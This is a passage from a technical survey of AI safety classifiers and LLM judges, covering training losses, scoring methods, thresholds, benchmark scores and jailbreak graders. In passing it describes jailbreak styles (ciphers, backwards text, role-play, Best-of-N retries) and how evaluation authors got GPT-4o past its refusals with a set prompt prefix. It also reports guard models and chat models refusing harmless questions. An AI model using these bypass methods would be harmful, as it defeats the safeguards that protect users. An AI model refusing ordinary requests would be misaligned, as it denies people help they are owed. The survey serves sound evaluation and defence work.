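L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one, and p is the predicted probability of harm. For a harmful example, the loss is 0.11 if p is 0.9, 0.69 if p is 0.5, and 4.6 if p is 0.01. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower the average loss. Llama Guard's training took 500 steps, about one pass through the data, on a single machine with eight GPUs.

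The loss is much larger for confident mistakes than for hesitant ones, which makes wrong labels damaging. If an annotator has marked a plainly harmful request as safe, a good model will have a large loss on that example, and further training will push it towards the annotator's mistake.

When the output is text, the loss is a sum over its tokens:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The input x contains the instruction, policy and conversation, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the correct output. For Llama Guard, that output consists of the verdict and any category codes.

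### Three ways to read out a score

A language model's last layer assigns a raw score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Llama Guard's developers chose "safe" and "unsafe" as answers because each is a single token, so the score is simply the probability of the first token:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / Σᵥ exp(zᵥ)

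The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. To get a score for one category, a developer can list only that category in the policy and read the same probability, but this requires a separate run for each category.

A second method compares only two tokens. ShieldGemma, a family of guard models that Google released in 2024, answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a text violates the policy. The score ignores the rest of the vocabulary:

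p = exp(z_Yes) / (exp(z_Yes) + exp(z_No))

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3, "No" 0.1, and other ways to begin an answer the remaining 0.6. The raw probability of "Yes" is 0.3, but its score relative to "No" is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. After finetuning, nearly all of the probability falls on the two permitted answers, so the two methods give almost the same result. They can differ a lot for a general model without this training.

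The third method replaces the vocabulary layer with a classification head, a small layer with one output per label. In its simplest form it computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of numbers that the model has computed for the text by its final layer, w and b are learned, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A head can score many labels at once and writes no text. The developer has to train it from scratch, however, and the resulting classifier can't explain its verdict.

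Writing text is slow because a model produces one token at a time. Zaratiana and colleagues timed several guard models on 64-token inputs. ShieldGemma 27B took 85 milliseconds, while Qwen3Guard 8B took 426 despite having less than a third of the parameters. ShieldGemma produces a single token, whereas Qwen3Guard writes out a verdict and a category in a fixed format.

Lek and colleagues tried something quite different with their own guard model, LLaDA-Guard. Most guard models estimate which label is likelier given the text. LLaDA-Guard estimates how likely the text would be under each label:

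s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and measures how well it can fill them in when the text is labelled unsafe and when it is labelled safe. It flags the text if the "unsafe" label gives the better reconstruction. The standard setup requires six runs per text, three for each label. With the same weights, this method had an average F1 about four points higher than predicting the verdict directly. Lek and colleagues had trained those weights for reconstruction, so the comparison favours their method. LLaDA-Guard was also the best calibrated of the 13 models they tested, with an expected calibration error of 0.09, against 0.14 for the largest Qwen3Guard.

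### From score to threshold

The right threshold depends on how common harm was in the training data. Alibaba's Qwen team, in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), found that doubling the share of safe examples made its model more permissive, so that some borderline items changed from unsafe to safe. If a model has learned its training set well, a developer can correct for the difference between that set and real traffic:

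corrected log-odds = model's log-odds + log(π / (1 − π)) − log(π₀ / (1 − π₀))

Here π₀ is the share of harmful items in training and π is their share in traffic. For a model trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless items and used on traffic that is 0.1% harmful, the correction subtracts 6.9 from the log-odds, which turns a score of 0.99 into 0.09. The formula holds only if harmful and harmless conversations look the same in traffic as in training. This is rarely true, so the developer also needs to test the threshold on real harmless conversations.

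The Qwen team used the same effect to find borderline cases. They split their training data in half and trained two models on one half, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples so that one model flagged more readily than the other. Both models then labelled the other half, and the team marked an item "controversial" if the two models disagreed. They then swapped the halves and repeated this. Qwen3Guard's strict mode counts controversial items as unsafe, and its loose mode counts them as safe. These items' labels depend on how cautious the model is, and people may not disagree about the same items.

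### More tasks, more data and explanations

WildGuard, a 7B model from 2024, classifies three things at once: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The refusal label helps testers find chat models that are too cautious. When a chat model refuses a harmless prompt, the prompt and response are both labeled safe, so the harm labels alone would miss the problem.

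Training sets have also grown much larger since Llama Guard, mainly because language models now write and label most of the examples. ShieldGemma relied on synthetic data in 2024. Qwen3Guard, which comes in 0.6B, 4B and 8B sizes, was trained on 1.19 million items, over 80 times as many as Meta labelled for Llama Guard. About 27% of the items are in Chinese and 22% in English, and Qwen3Guard used machine translation to extend the data to 15 more languages.

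The Qwen team took several steps to make the synthetic examples useful:

- For each category they compiled keywords, such as "TNT" and "black powder" for explosives, and had a model write prompts around each one.
- They paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same form. "How to make a bomb" goes with "How to make a cake", so that the classifier doesn't learn to react to the word "make".
- They used base models, which have had no safety training, to write harmful responses, because ordinary chat models rarely produce them.
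- Several Qwen models voted on the labels. On a set that people had labelled, the votes reached an F1 above 0.9.

An F1 just above 0.9 still leaves a fair number of wrong labels among 1.19 million, and the report describes noise in the training data. To reduce the noise, the team used a larger model, trained on one half of the data, to correct the labels in the other half.

*ExpGuard* used a similar method for finance, medicine and law. Its developers gathered 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful prompts about them. GPT-4o usually refused until they began their instructions with "I have an idea for a prompt:". Three models from different companies then labelled each item, and the developers kept only those that at least two models put in the same category. They also discarded near-duplicates and items whose label contradicted the purpose GPT-4o had written them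 for.

They then retrained the classifier, leaving out one source of data at a time. Leaving out the specialised synthetic examples lowered F1 on specialised prompts from 0.93 to 0.85 but barely changed scores on the public test sets. Leaving out the prompts that people had written lowered F1 on public response tests from 0.79 to 0.74. Synthetic data thus seems to help mostly with what it was written to cover. The second result is harder to interpret because the human-written prompts made up about half of the training set, and removing that much data of any kind would probably lower performance.

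Alibaba's *YuFeng-XGuard* gives a verdict first and an explanation afterwards. Its first output token is a code for "safe" or for one of 28 risk categories. A provider that needs a fast decision can stop there, and a reviewer who wants reasons can let the model continue. The training objective adds the two parts together:

log P(Y | X) = log P(verdict | X) + log P(explanation | verdict, X)

The developers argue that training a model to explain its verdicts also improves the verdicts. That could be true, because learning to write explanations adjusts the same parameters that produce the verdicts. In use, though, the model gives its verdict before it writes the explanation, so the explanation can't affect the verdict. A reviewer shouldn't treat the explanation as a record of why the model flagged something.

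YuFeng-XGuard has a separate threshold for each category and flags a text only if the most likely category's probability exceeds that category's threshold. This rule can miss harmful text when the model splits probability among several harmful categories. Suppose a request gets 0.40 for malicious code, 0.35 for hacking and 0.25 for safe. With thresholds of 0.5, the classifier labels it safe, although the harmful categories total 0.75. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful categories before applying a threshold would avoid this.

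The developers report 2.8 million training examples, but that number includes the same items formatted with several different instructions. They trained the 0.6B version by distillation, teaching it to reproduce the output probabilities of the 8B version.

### Training data from a written constitution

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its announcement of the first such system, Anthropic describes building training data from a constitution, a list of allowed and forbidden classes of content. For example, the constitution allows recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas.

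Anthropic's researchers use Claude to generate many prompts and answers for every class, both harmful and harmless. They then add versions translated into other languages or rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, and train the classifiers on the full set. Each example comes from a particular rule, so it has a label as soon as Claude writes it. When a new kind of attack appears, the researchers can change the constitution and generate new data without hiring people to label thousands of conversations.

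The allowed classes matter as much as the forbidden ones. A classifier that has seen chemistry only in requests for weapons could learn to flag all chemistry, and examples about mustard, cleaning products or homework teach it where the boundary is. Synthetic questions may still differ from what people really ask, so Anthropic also trains on a fixed set of harmless queries that a contractor wrote. Even so, the prototype that outside red-teamers attacked refused too many harmless questions, so Anthropic had to revise the system to refuse fewer.

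The research paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first system, which used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier reads only the response, and it can stop many jailbreaks because the forbidden content has to appear there eventually. An attacker can get around it by having the model answer in a cipher, but the input classifier can catch the request for a cipher in the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues later built an exchange classifier that reads the prompt and response together.

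### Scoring a response as it streams

Anthropic's output classifier and one version of Qwen3Guard score a response while the guarded model is still writing it. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, the Qwen version has one classification head that rates the text so far as safe, controversial or unsafe after each new token, and a second head that predicts the type of harm. The Qwen team reports that this streaming version is modestly less accurate than the one that classifies finished text.

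Models like Qwen3 are well suited to this because they are decoders, which read from left to right. Their computations for earlier tokens stay valid when another token arrives, so the classifier has to process only the new one. An encoder's computation for each token depends on the tokens after it as well as those before it, so the encoder has to process the whole text again when the text grows.

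Streaming also makes false alarms more likely, because each token is another chance for the score to cross the threshold. If every token in a harmless 500-token answer had an independent 0.01% chance of triggering a flag, the classifier would cut off about 5% of such answers. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring tokens have similar scores. A developer still has to choose the threshold based on the highest score in each harmless answer.

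### Scores on public test sets

The table gives F1 scores on four public test sets, two of prompts and two of responses. In 2026, Lek and colleagues tested their own model, LLaDA-Guard, and every model above it in the table on the same data, with a threshold of 0.5 and Qwen3Guard in strict mode. Alibaba tested YuFeng-XGuard, and Zaratiana and colleagues tested GLiGuard.

| Model | Size | ToxicChat (prompts) | OpenAI Moderation (prompts) | BeaverTails (responses) | XSTest (responses) | Tested by |
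|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.90 | Outside team |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.89 | Outside team |
| ShieldGemma | 9B | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.87 | Outside team |
| ShieldGemma | 27B | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.35 | Outside team |
| NemoGuard | 8B | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.89 | Outside team |
| WildGuard | 7B | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.95 | Outside team |
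| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.89 | Outside team |
| Qwen3Guard | 8B | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.92 | Outside team |
| LLaDA-Guard | 8B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.93 | Its developers |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Its developers |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8B | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.89 | Its developers |
| GLiGuard | 0.3B | not reported | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.74 | Its developers |

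No model is best on every benchmark. Llama Guard 3 is among the best on OpenAI Moderation and among the worst on BeaverTails, while Qwen3Guard shows the opposite pattern. The right choice therefore depends on whether a developer needs to screen prompts or responses.

Results for the same model can depend heavily on who runs the test. The 27B ShieldGemma has an F1 of 0.51 on OpenAI Moderation in the table, but the Qwen team measured 0.81. On BeaverTails, the table shows 0.29 and the Qwen team measured 0.68. The threshold, the policy wording or a technical fault could explain these gaps, and seeing only one of the figures would give readers the wrong idea about large guard models. Smaller differences are common. Alibaba measured 0.64 for WildGuard on ToxicChat, while Lek and colleagues measured 0.71, so YuFeng-XGuard's ToxicChat scores would probably be higher in Lek and colleagues' setup.

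Developers also make choices that favour their own models. The Qwen team reports an average F1 of 0.90 for its 8B model on seven sets of English prompts, ahead of all competitors, but it used whichever of the model's two modes scored better on each set. A provider has to pick one mode without knowing the correct labels. With either mode fixed, the average is about 0.86, slightly below the 0.87 that the team reports for the rival model PolyGuard.

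### Do small encoders match large decoders?

Most guard models are decoders with billions of parameters. Zaratiana and colleagues argue that this is wasteful, because sorting text into categories doesn't require a model that can write. Their GLiGuard is an encoder with 0.3B parameters. Its input lists the names of the tasks and labels, then the text to check, with a marker before each label. The encoder relates every part of the input to every other, so the numbers it computes at each marker reflect both the label and the text. A small network turns those numbers into a score for that label. In a single run, GLiGuard can classify a text by safety, 14 types of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies.

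The GLiGuard paper claims that the model competes with decoders 23 to 90 times its size. GLiGuard's F1 averages 0.877 on five sets of prompts and 0.827 on four sets of responses, compared with 0.894 and 0.841 for the best decoder on each. Its training data came from WildGuard, so the most informative comparison is with the 7B WildGuard model, a much larger decoder trained on largely the same examples. WildGuard averages 0.880 on prompts and 0.824 on responses, so the two models seem to perform about equally well.

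On prompts, the claim is fairly well supported. Two of the five test sets, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain only harmful prompts, so they don't measure false alarms. Without those two, GLiGuard and WildGuard both average 0.81, and the best decoder, NemoGuard, averages 0.83. GLiGuard had a small advantage because its developers chose its decision rule by comparing results on these same test sets. The rule flags a text if either the safety task or the harm-category task detects harm. It raised the average by 0.7 points, with gains on the two all-harmful sets and a loss of 4 points on OpenAI Moderation.

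The result for responses depends mostly on one test set, SafeRLHF, where the GLiGuard paper reports 0.85 for GLiGuard, 0.71 for Qwen3Guard and 0.64 for WildGuard. But Lek and colleagues and Alibaba each measured about 0.90 or higher for both decoders on SafeRLHF. The decoder scores in the GLiGuard paper match those in the Qwen team's report, so Zaratiana and colleagues probably copied them and may have tested GLiGuard on a different selection of SafeRLHF items. Without SafeRLHF, GLiGuard averages 0.82 on responses, while Qwen3Guard and WildGuard average 0.89 and 0.88. Most of the difference comes from XSTest, where GLiGuard scores 0.74 and WildGuard 0.95. The scores may also not be comparable, because Zaratiana and colleagues describe theirs as macro-F1 and the Qwen team labels its scores only as F1.

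GLiGuard's speed advantage is clearer, although the paper probably overstates it. GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds on a short input and 73 on one of 1,024 tokens, while the 8B Qwen3Guard took 426 and 486. Part of that gap comes from the text Qwen3Guard generates, which a provider could cut short after the verdict. The 27B ShieldGemma, which generates one token, took about three times as long as GLiGuard on the short input. In the same tests, the 4B Qwen3Guard was far slower than the 8B version and processed no more texts per second in large batches than one at a time, which suggests the decoders weren't running efficiently.

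Small decoders can also come close to large ones. In Alibaba's tests, the distilled 0.6B YuFeng-XGuard averaged within a point of the 8B version on both prompts and responses. In Lek and colleagues' tests, the 0.6B Qwen3Guard had an average F1 of 0.80 and the 8B version 0.83. Their false alarm rates differed more. On PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as how to kill a mosquito, the small Qwen3Guard flagged 32% and the large one 20%. A provider could use a small model of either type to pick out prompts for a second check, but the published scores don't justify replacing a large decoder with GLiGuard for judging responses.

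## How does a prompted language model judge a conversation?

The simplest prompted judge is a general language model that receives a policy, a conversation and an instruction to answer 0 or 1. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* gives the example "Return exactly one character: 0 or 1", where 1 means a violation and 0 means no violation.

When a judge outputs only 0 or 1, the provider has no threshold to adjust. If the judge flags 5% of harmless conversations and the provider can accept only 1%, someone has to rewrite the prompt and test it again. The judge may also fail to give a label. For example, a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests may refuse when asked only to label a question about nerve agents.

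### Scoring two fixed answers

McKenzie and colleagues got around both problems by never letting the judge write anything. A language model assigns a probability to any text that could come next, including text it would be unlikely to produce. The researchers gave the judge a conversation and a question about its stakes, then computed the likelihood of two fixed continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other calling it low-stakes. The log-likelihood of a continuation, ℓ, is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A softmax turns the two values into a score:

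p(high-stakes) = exp(ℓ_high) / (exp(ℓ_high) + exp(ℓ_low))

Suppose a parent asks how much fever medicine a two-year-old can safely have, and the model assigns log-likelihoods of −2.0 to "high-stakes" and −3.1 to "low-stakes". Their exponentials are 0.135 and 0.045, so the score is 0.135 / 0.180 = 0.75. The score depends only on the difference of 1.1, so log-likelihoods of −12.0 and −13.1 would give the same result.

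In this example, the two continuations together have a probability of 18%. As with ShieldGemma's "Yes" and "No", the score leaves out the other 82%, which includes any refusal. McKenzie and colleagues chose the method because refusals were common on their test data. The score may be less reliable when nearly all the probability is on a refusal, since it then depends on two answers that the model would almost never give. The method also requires access to the model's token probabilities, which model providers don't always share.

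Most of the prompted judges in the study were poorly calibrated, so a provider would have to set the threshold using labelled conversations.

The wording of the question matters too. McKenzie and colleagues wrote four versions. Three asked for a sentence, a single word or a letter, and the fourth put the question after the conversation. No version was best for every model, and the choice made the most difference for small models. They also tried letting judges reason in writing before answering. This raised the mean AUROC of Gemma 3 12B from 0.91 to 0.96, but the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, gave invalid answers 77% of the time, and its AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.54. For Llama 3.3 70B, the paper reports a drop from 0.97 to 0.93 but elsewhere gives 0.93 for the same model without written reasoning, so reasoning may have made no difference.

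### gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a judge that reasons from a written policy. It comes in two sizes, 20b and 120b, both with public weights. OpenAI finetuned them from its general gpt-oss models, following the approach behind its internal tool, Safety Reasoner. To train that tool, OpenAI had a model label content under a policy and rewarded it when its labels matched those of human experts.

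The model receives the policy in the system message and the text to classify in the user message. That text can be one message, one answer or a whole chat. The system message also has a setting for reasoning effort, which can be low, medium (the default) or high. Higher effort lets the model compare several sections of the policy, but takes longer.

The model writes its reasoning in one channel and its verdict in another. The developer specifies the verdict's format, which can be a single digit, a digit with the code of the violated rule, or a longer record with a confidence level and a short rationale. OpenAI claims that asking for a rationale makes the model reason more carefully, but gives no measurements. The confidence level is a word the model writes, such as "high", so a provider can't set a cutoff as finely as with a likelihood score.

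A reviewer can read the model's reasoning to see how it reached a verdict, but the reasoning may misstate the policy. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), it can contain hallucinations, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model is supposed to interpret.

The same report compares the models with Safety Reasoner, with the general model gpt-5-thinking and with the gpt-oss models before finetuning:

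| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1 on OpenAI Moderation | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 0.829 | 0.793 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 0.828 | 0.813 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 0.804 | 0.767 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 0.787 | 0.759 |

Multi-policy accuracy is a strict measure because the judge receives several policies at once and must match the reference label on every one for its answer to count as correct. If errors were independent, a judge that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies would score only 48%. OpenAI doesn't report how many policies it used, so readers can't calculate the accuracy on a single policy. The measure also doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses.

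Finetuning raised multi-policy accuracy by 11 to 14 points, but it raised F1 on the public datasets by only about 3 to 4 points. General models probably already recognise hate and threats of violence well, so extra training in reading policies helps less on those datasets. The internal test may also favour the finetuned models over gpt-5-thinking, because the test uses OpenAI's own policies and labels, and OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner to agree with OpenAI's experts.

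OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks. It also acknowledges that reasoning takes a lot of time and compute, which makes it hard to apply to everything on a platform. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of OpenAI's total compute, even though faster classifiers select much of what Safety Reasoner evaluates.

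### Longer policies and newer judges

Real policies often have dozens of rules, with exceptions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,000 synthetic conversations, each paired with three policies. The first has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in total. The third has a similar structure but uses invented concepts, so a judge can't rely on prior knowledge about harm. The judge has to list exactly the rules that the conversation violates, usually five to seven.

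| Judge | Independent rules | With exceptions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The last two rows show that gpt-oss-safeguard could apply most individual rules but not a whole policy at once. Asking about one rule at a time raised its exact matches on the second type of policy from 2% to 42%. This takes about 29 runs per conversation and requires someone to work out beforehand which exceptions belong to which rule. More reasoning effort helped GPT-5.5 most with invented concepts and little with independent rules.

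When the rules were independent, a common mistake was to react to a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the speaker agreed with it. For example, GPT-5.5 sometimes flagged a chatbot for a claim that the chatbot had only attributed to someone else or denied. When the rules had exceptions, judges often applied an exception because a single phrase seemed to fit, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out.

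These percentages probably understate the judges' accuracy. Other language models set the answer key by majority vote, and human experts checked only a sample of it. If 1% of the labels for individual rules were wrong, a perfect judge would disagree with the answer key on about 15% of the 16-rule policies.

Developers have since released smaller judges for custom policies. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters that read a policy and a record of an AI agent's behaviour, write an analysis, and then list the violated rules. The 4B model's yes/no verdicts were 89% accurate on the AdaptiveSafety test and 72% accurate on DynaBench. Zhang and colleagues point out that many of DynaBench's rules are ordinary instructions such as "Never use emojis", so a DynaBench score is weak evidence of how well a model detects harmful conversations.

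### How policy wording changes verdicts

OpenAI recommends dividing a policy into instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. The policy should specify which rule takes priority when rules conflict, and avoid words like "generally" and "usually", which make it unclear when a rule applies. Early testing suggested that a policy works best at 400 to 600 tokens, though the model can handle about 10,000. Adding more policies to the same prompt lowers accuracy slightly.

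The examples should include pairs of similar requests that fall on opposite sides of the policy's boundary. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, including one on dangerous activities. That policy allows a user to ask where to buy Benadryl, an allergy medicine, but treats asking where to buy it to try "the challenge", a dare to take an overdose, as a violation. Without such a pair, a judge might flag both questions or neither.

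All this advice assumes that judges follow the policy they are given. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 13 judges, including gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. Their base policy covers misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation and violence or hate, and generally permits neutral information about these topics. Removing this policy barely changed the judges' accuracy, which suggests that they were mostly applying ideas of harm learned in training.

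The researchers then rewrote the policy. One version made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. A stricter version made even neutral information about any of the five topics unsafe. They measured how often the verdict changed:

steerability = (1/N) Σ 1{f(xᵢ | s′) ≠ f(xᵢ | s)}

Here f(xᵢ | s) is the verdict on prompt i under the old policy s, s′ is the new policy, N is the number of prompts, and 1{…} is 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 otherwise. On 779 prompts in four languages, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts, when following the new policies would have meant changing over 15%.

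To test whether the judges could follow an unfamiliar rule, Alloula and colleagues gave them an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. Most judges applied it correctly to texts about sports. A second experiment kept the rewritten safety policies but removed every mention of safety and called the two classes "1" and "2", which more than doubled steerability. A developer with an unusual policy could therefore try neutral class names. Asking for 0 or 1 may not be enough if the prompt still labels those classes "safe" and "violates", as the template in OpenAI's guide does.

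The experiment may underestimate judges that reason at length, because it limited answers to 512 tokens and told the judges not to explain themselves. OpenAI advises against capping gpt-oss-safeguard's output. *LPG* (2026) reports evidence that reasoning helps. It took conversations that violated a policy and deleted only the violated rule, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to follow custom policies, switched in only 36%. Reordering the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%.

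Judges made some use of facts they hadn't learned in training. Alloula and colleagues collected 194 prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024 and added a short explanation of the unfamiliar term to each. The explanations raised the average F1 by 0.06. A provider could use a glossary of new terms to keep a judge current without retraining it.

### Grading answers to jailbreaks

Researchers who study jailbreaks use judges to decide whether an attack worked. Early studies often counted an attack as a success if the answer didn't begin with a standard refusal phrase. That overstates the danger, because a model may answer "Sure!" and then write something vague or useless.

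StrongREJECT, from 2024, replaces the single verdict with a rubric. The judge first decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how convincing and how specific it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (convincing + specific) / 2

A refusal scores 0. A non-refusal rated 0.5 for convincingness and 0 for specificity scores 0.25. HarmBench instead uses a classifier finetuned from Llama 2 13B. The classifier takes as input a description of the harmful behaviour and the model's answer, and outputs whether the answer is an instance of that behaviour.

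*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) reports that in the rubric's original evaluation, its scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. For answers that people had rated at least partly harmful, the average difference was 0.20. The overall average is lower because it includes clear refusals, which are easy to grade.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six graders with human labels on the same data. Five of the graders are prompts, which Mu ran on an uncensored version of Qwen because it would rarely refuse to grade. On 400 answers, JADES agreed with the human labels most often, at 92.3%, followed by StrongREJECT at 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier at 88.3%. JADES splits each harmful question into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. Its developers had created those 400 labels, but it also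 came first on a second dataset from another team.

That second dataset has 330 answers, none of them refusals, and people judged 73 to be successful jailbreaks. The JailbreakBench judge prompt, which asks for one overall verdict, was right 85.5% of the time, while a grader that always answered "failed" would have been right 78% of the time. More than a third of the answers that the JailbreakBench judge labeled successful were failures. StrongREJECT and JADES used the same underlying model as this judge, so their advantage over it must come from how they divide up the task.

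### How far to trust the graders

People also disagree about some of these answers. For *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 answers to jailbreaks and agreed on 93.4%. Three language models agreed with one expert or the other on 88.5% to 97.1%, about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches a much more negative conclusion, that judges do only slightly better than chance on answers to attacks. It uses 6,642 human labels, far more than the other studies. But the researchers labelled only answers that a finetuned version of StrongREJECT had already marked as harmful. This excluded nearly all the obvious refusals, so the result describes performance on hard cases. The four judges the paper compared, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, were finetuned models from 2024 or earlier, so it's unclear how a current general model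 would do on the same answers.

The labels still reflect poorly on StrongREJECT. People judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers (22%) harmful, even though the labelling rules counted partial compliance and unworkable instructions as harmful. One reason is that some attacks make many attempts. The Best-of-N attack sends up to 10,000 variations of a prompt and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless answers, 10,000 harmless answers would produce about ten false positives, and a single one is enough for the attack to be counted as a success.

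Agreement with people also depends on which model wrote the answers. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports especially low agreement between people and a GPT-4.1 mini judge on answers from DeepSeek and Qwen3. Llama Guard made the opposite mistake, flagging many harmless answers. Judges also often disagree with each other. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports only moderate correlations between the verdicts of every pair of judges it compared, including judges of the same type.

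A judge's performance also depends on the subject of the conversation. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges handle explicit harms such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. The study measured consistency and had no human labels to check verdicts against, so it shows more about where verdicts are unstable than how often they are wrong. The finding is a particular concern for anyone using a judge to find high-stakes conversations, because these often involve financial or medical advice.

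Some of the judges' errors come from the style of an answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. An apology usually signals a refusal, but a model can apologise and then provide the harmful instructions.

Researchers can partly correct for a judge's false positives by having people check a sample of the answers it flags. If a judge flags 40% of attack attempts as successful but only 22% of those flags are correct, the corrected success rate is about 9%. The sample has to come from the same attack and model as the rate being corrected, because a judge's precision can differ greatly between attacks and between models.

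## Do specialised classifiers detect more than general language models asked to judge?

Two studies seem to conflict on this question. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) found in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* that general models with a very short prompt beat every specialised product they compared. A year later, Waibl and colleagues, including Mariaccia, found that the best finetuned classifiers catch about as much harmful content as the best general models and answer about five times faster.

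The two results conflict less than they seem to. At least two of the five products in the first study were jailbreak detectors, which were not trained to recognise plainly worded harmful requests. General models did better overall on jailbreaks in both studies.

### BELLS: general models came first

Mariaccia and colleagues' BELLS benchmark has 990 direct prompts, split equally between harmless, borderline and harmful. The harmful ones cover 11 categories with 30 prompts each. The benchmark also has over 5,000 adversarial prompts, which put a request into a jailbreak. Some encode the request or write it backwards, some make it part of a story or role-play, and some come from a program that rewrites a request until a model complies. Stories and role-play make up about 85% of the harmful jailbreaks.

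In early 2025, the researchers ran these prompts through five safety products and six general models. They told the general models to output 0 for benign and 1 for harmful. They then combined the results into one score:

score = ¼ × detection on jailbreaks + ¼ × detection on direct prompts + ½ × (1 − false positive rate)

The false positive rate covers only harmless prompts without a jailbreak. A system that flagged either everything or nothing would score 0.5.

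| System | Type | Direct prompts detected | Jailbreaks detected | False positive rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Grok 2 | General | 84.0% | 89.0% | 7.2% | 0.896 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | General | 80.7% | 82.7% | 11.5% | 0.851 |
| DeepSeek V3 | General | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
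| Mistral Large | General | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo | Product | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | Product | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | Product | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit | Product | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard | Product | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

The two detection columns appear to be swapped in the original paper, and the table above corrects this. The paper also lists detection rates on direct prompts for each harm category. Lakera Guard's eleven rates average 66.5% and LangKit's average 23.4%, which match the paper's jailbreak figures rather than its direct-prompt figures. The swap doesn't affect the scores, because both detection rates have the same weight.

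All six general models scored higher than all five products, although the gap between Mistral Large and NeMo is far smaller than the margin of error. Mariaccia and colleagues call this a "bitter lesson", after the idea that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake specialised ones. They recommend building monitors on strong general models and expect newer models to strengthen the trend. GPT-4 may have had a slight advantage because it drafted the labels before people reviewed the harmful and borderline prompts.

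### What the five products were for

Protect AI's LLM Guard and Meta's Prompt Guard are designed to detect jailbreaks. They can work as designed and still miss a direct harmful request such as "How do I build a bomb?", which is not a jailbreak. LLM Guard caught 80% of the jailbreaks, more than DeepSeek V3 or Mistral Large did, but almost none of the direct requests.

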